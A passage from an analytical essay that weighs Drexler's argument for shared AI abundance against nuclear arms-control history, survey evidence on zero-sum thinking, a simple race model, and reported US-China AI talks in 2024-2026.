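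The test-ban talks show the limits of what scientists could achieve without political agreement. In 1962, Pugwash scientists proposed sealed, automatic stations to detect underground tests, which would reduce the need for inspectors. Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections, so talks on a complete ban failed. The 1963 treaty covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without visiting the other, and both sides went on testing underground. By then the Cuban missile crisis had given both governments something like Drexler's hard shove, and voters were worried about radioactive fallout.

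Persuading one side also wasn't enough. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 and let American scientists set up monitoring equipment near a Soviet test site in 1986. But the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth have also argued that Soviet economic decline explains much of the retreat from the Cold War that others credit to new ideas.

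The parallel with Drexler's plan is imperfect because the nuclear experts were mostly asking governments to avoid a shared disaster, not to decide how to divide great wealth. The missile treaty also restricted the kind of weapon that Drexler wants to build in huge numbers, so his position is in some ways closer to Kosygin's in 1967. And the agreement lasted only as long as both governments accepted the reasoning behind it, ending when the United States withdrew in 2002.

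### Zero-sum thinking

People may find shared abundance easier to believe in if they have lived through growth. Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn, Sandra Sequeira and Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed 20,400 Americans about zero-sum thinking, the belief that one group's gains tend to come at the expense of others. This belief was weaker among people whose families had been upwardly mobile and stronger among people whose ancestors had been enslaved. In international survey data, they also found that people who had experienced faster economic growth in their first twenty years thought in less zero-sum terms as adults.

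This fits Drexler's hope but suggests that the change may take a generation. The people in the study had experienced growth, while Drexler's hope depends on officials responding to growth that hasn't happened yet. The study's findings are correlations, and most of its questions concern groups within a country, where losing out doesn't usually mean being invaded. If the findings apply to foreign policy, younger Chinese officials, who grew up during the boom, might be more receptive than their elders. However, the findings are a poor guide to any single leader, such as Trump, who grew up in the long American boom after the Second World War.

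### How the message could backfire

Anyone who spreads the Paretotopian argument makes two claims, that the gains will be enormous and that each side can count on a share. A government might believe only the first. Suppose a state has 0.5 units today, logarithmic utility, and an even chance of taking 90 per cent of the total if it races. If it holds back, it gets half of the total unless its rival cheats. If it loses the race or its rival cheats, it keeps what it has today.

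This state should race if the total grows by half, even if it is certain of getting its share, but if the total grows a thousandfold, it should hold back when it sees more than a 54 per cent chance of getting its share. So if it is 80 per cent confident, hearing about the larger gains should persuade it to hold back. If it is 30 per cent confident, it would have raced anyway, and the news makes the advantage of racing about four and a half times as large. Advertising abundance before anyone has found a way to secure the shares may therefore make the race worse.

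The messenger also matters. In the 1980s, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed it to President Reagan, 90 per cent thought it was good for the United States or even-handed, compared with 80 per cent when they attributed it to a group of unnamed analysts and 44 per cent when they attributed it to Gorbachev. The result for the analysts is encouraging for track two talks. The experiment didn't involve promises of wealth, but a Chinese official would probably be just as suspicious of an American promise to share the gains from AI.

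Most of the people promising abundance in public run AI companies, and they have reasons to want faster development. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), Sam Altman wrote that without enough infrastructure, AI would become a scarce resource that people fought wars over. This resembles Drexler's argument, but it also supports building more data centres, which Altman's company, OpenAI, needs. The public is sceptical. In a survey the Pew Research Center published in 2025, 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of American adults.

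In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposed that democracies use AI to gain military superiority and offer its benefits to a growing group of countries in exchange for their support. Under this plan, the democracies' rivals would eventually do better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. The plan resembles coercive cooperation, except that the democracies would become dominant first. China's leaders would have good reason to see it as a demand for surrender.

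Large promised gains can also make safety rules look expensive. According to Frudd, Trump said in November 2026 that he was open to "reasonable" regulation of AI, but not if it would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

### The US-China talks

央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report from China's state broadcaster, says that US and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two countries' presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had been discussing limits on military AI in unofficial "track two" talks since 2019, much as Drexler recommends, though it is hard to show that these talks influenced the agreement.

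In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). According to the official Chinese account of their meeting, Xi said that the two countries should each play to their strengths rather than guard against each other (新华社, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈*, 2026).

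The Chinese commentary *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (中国经济网, 2026) went further and urged both countries to give up zero-sum thinking. It also criticised barriers to technology and trade, so an American official could dismiss it as a request for better chips. Negotiators had kept chips out of their preparatory talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former US officials defended AI dialogue with China in July partly because it would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may help win support at home, but it would hardly reassure Beijing.

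Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said their meeting would advance the new dialogue. His aims, as listed in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), covered shared risks, testing methods, human control and incident alerts. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue before the end of the month.

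After the meeting, Bessent said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese account, which also mentions security risks and human control. In public, the two sides talked about AI's dangers, though they may have discussed sharing its benefits in private.

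The two countries kept competing while they negotiated. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US government tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that September's limited results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes an agreement to share harder to reach.
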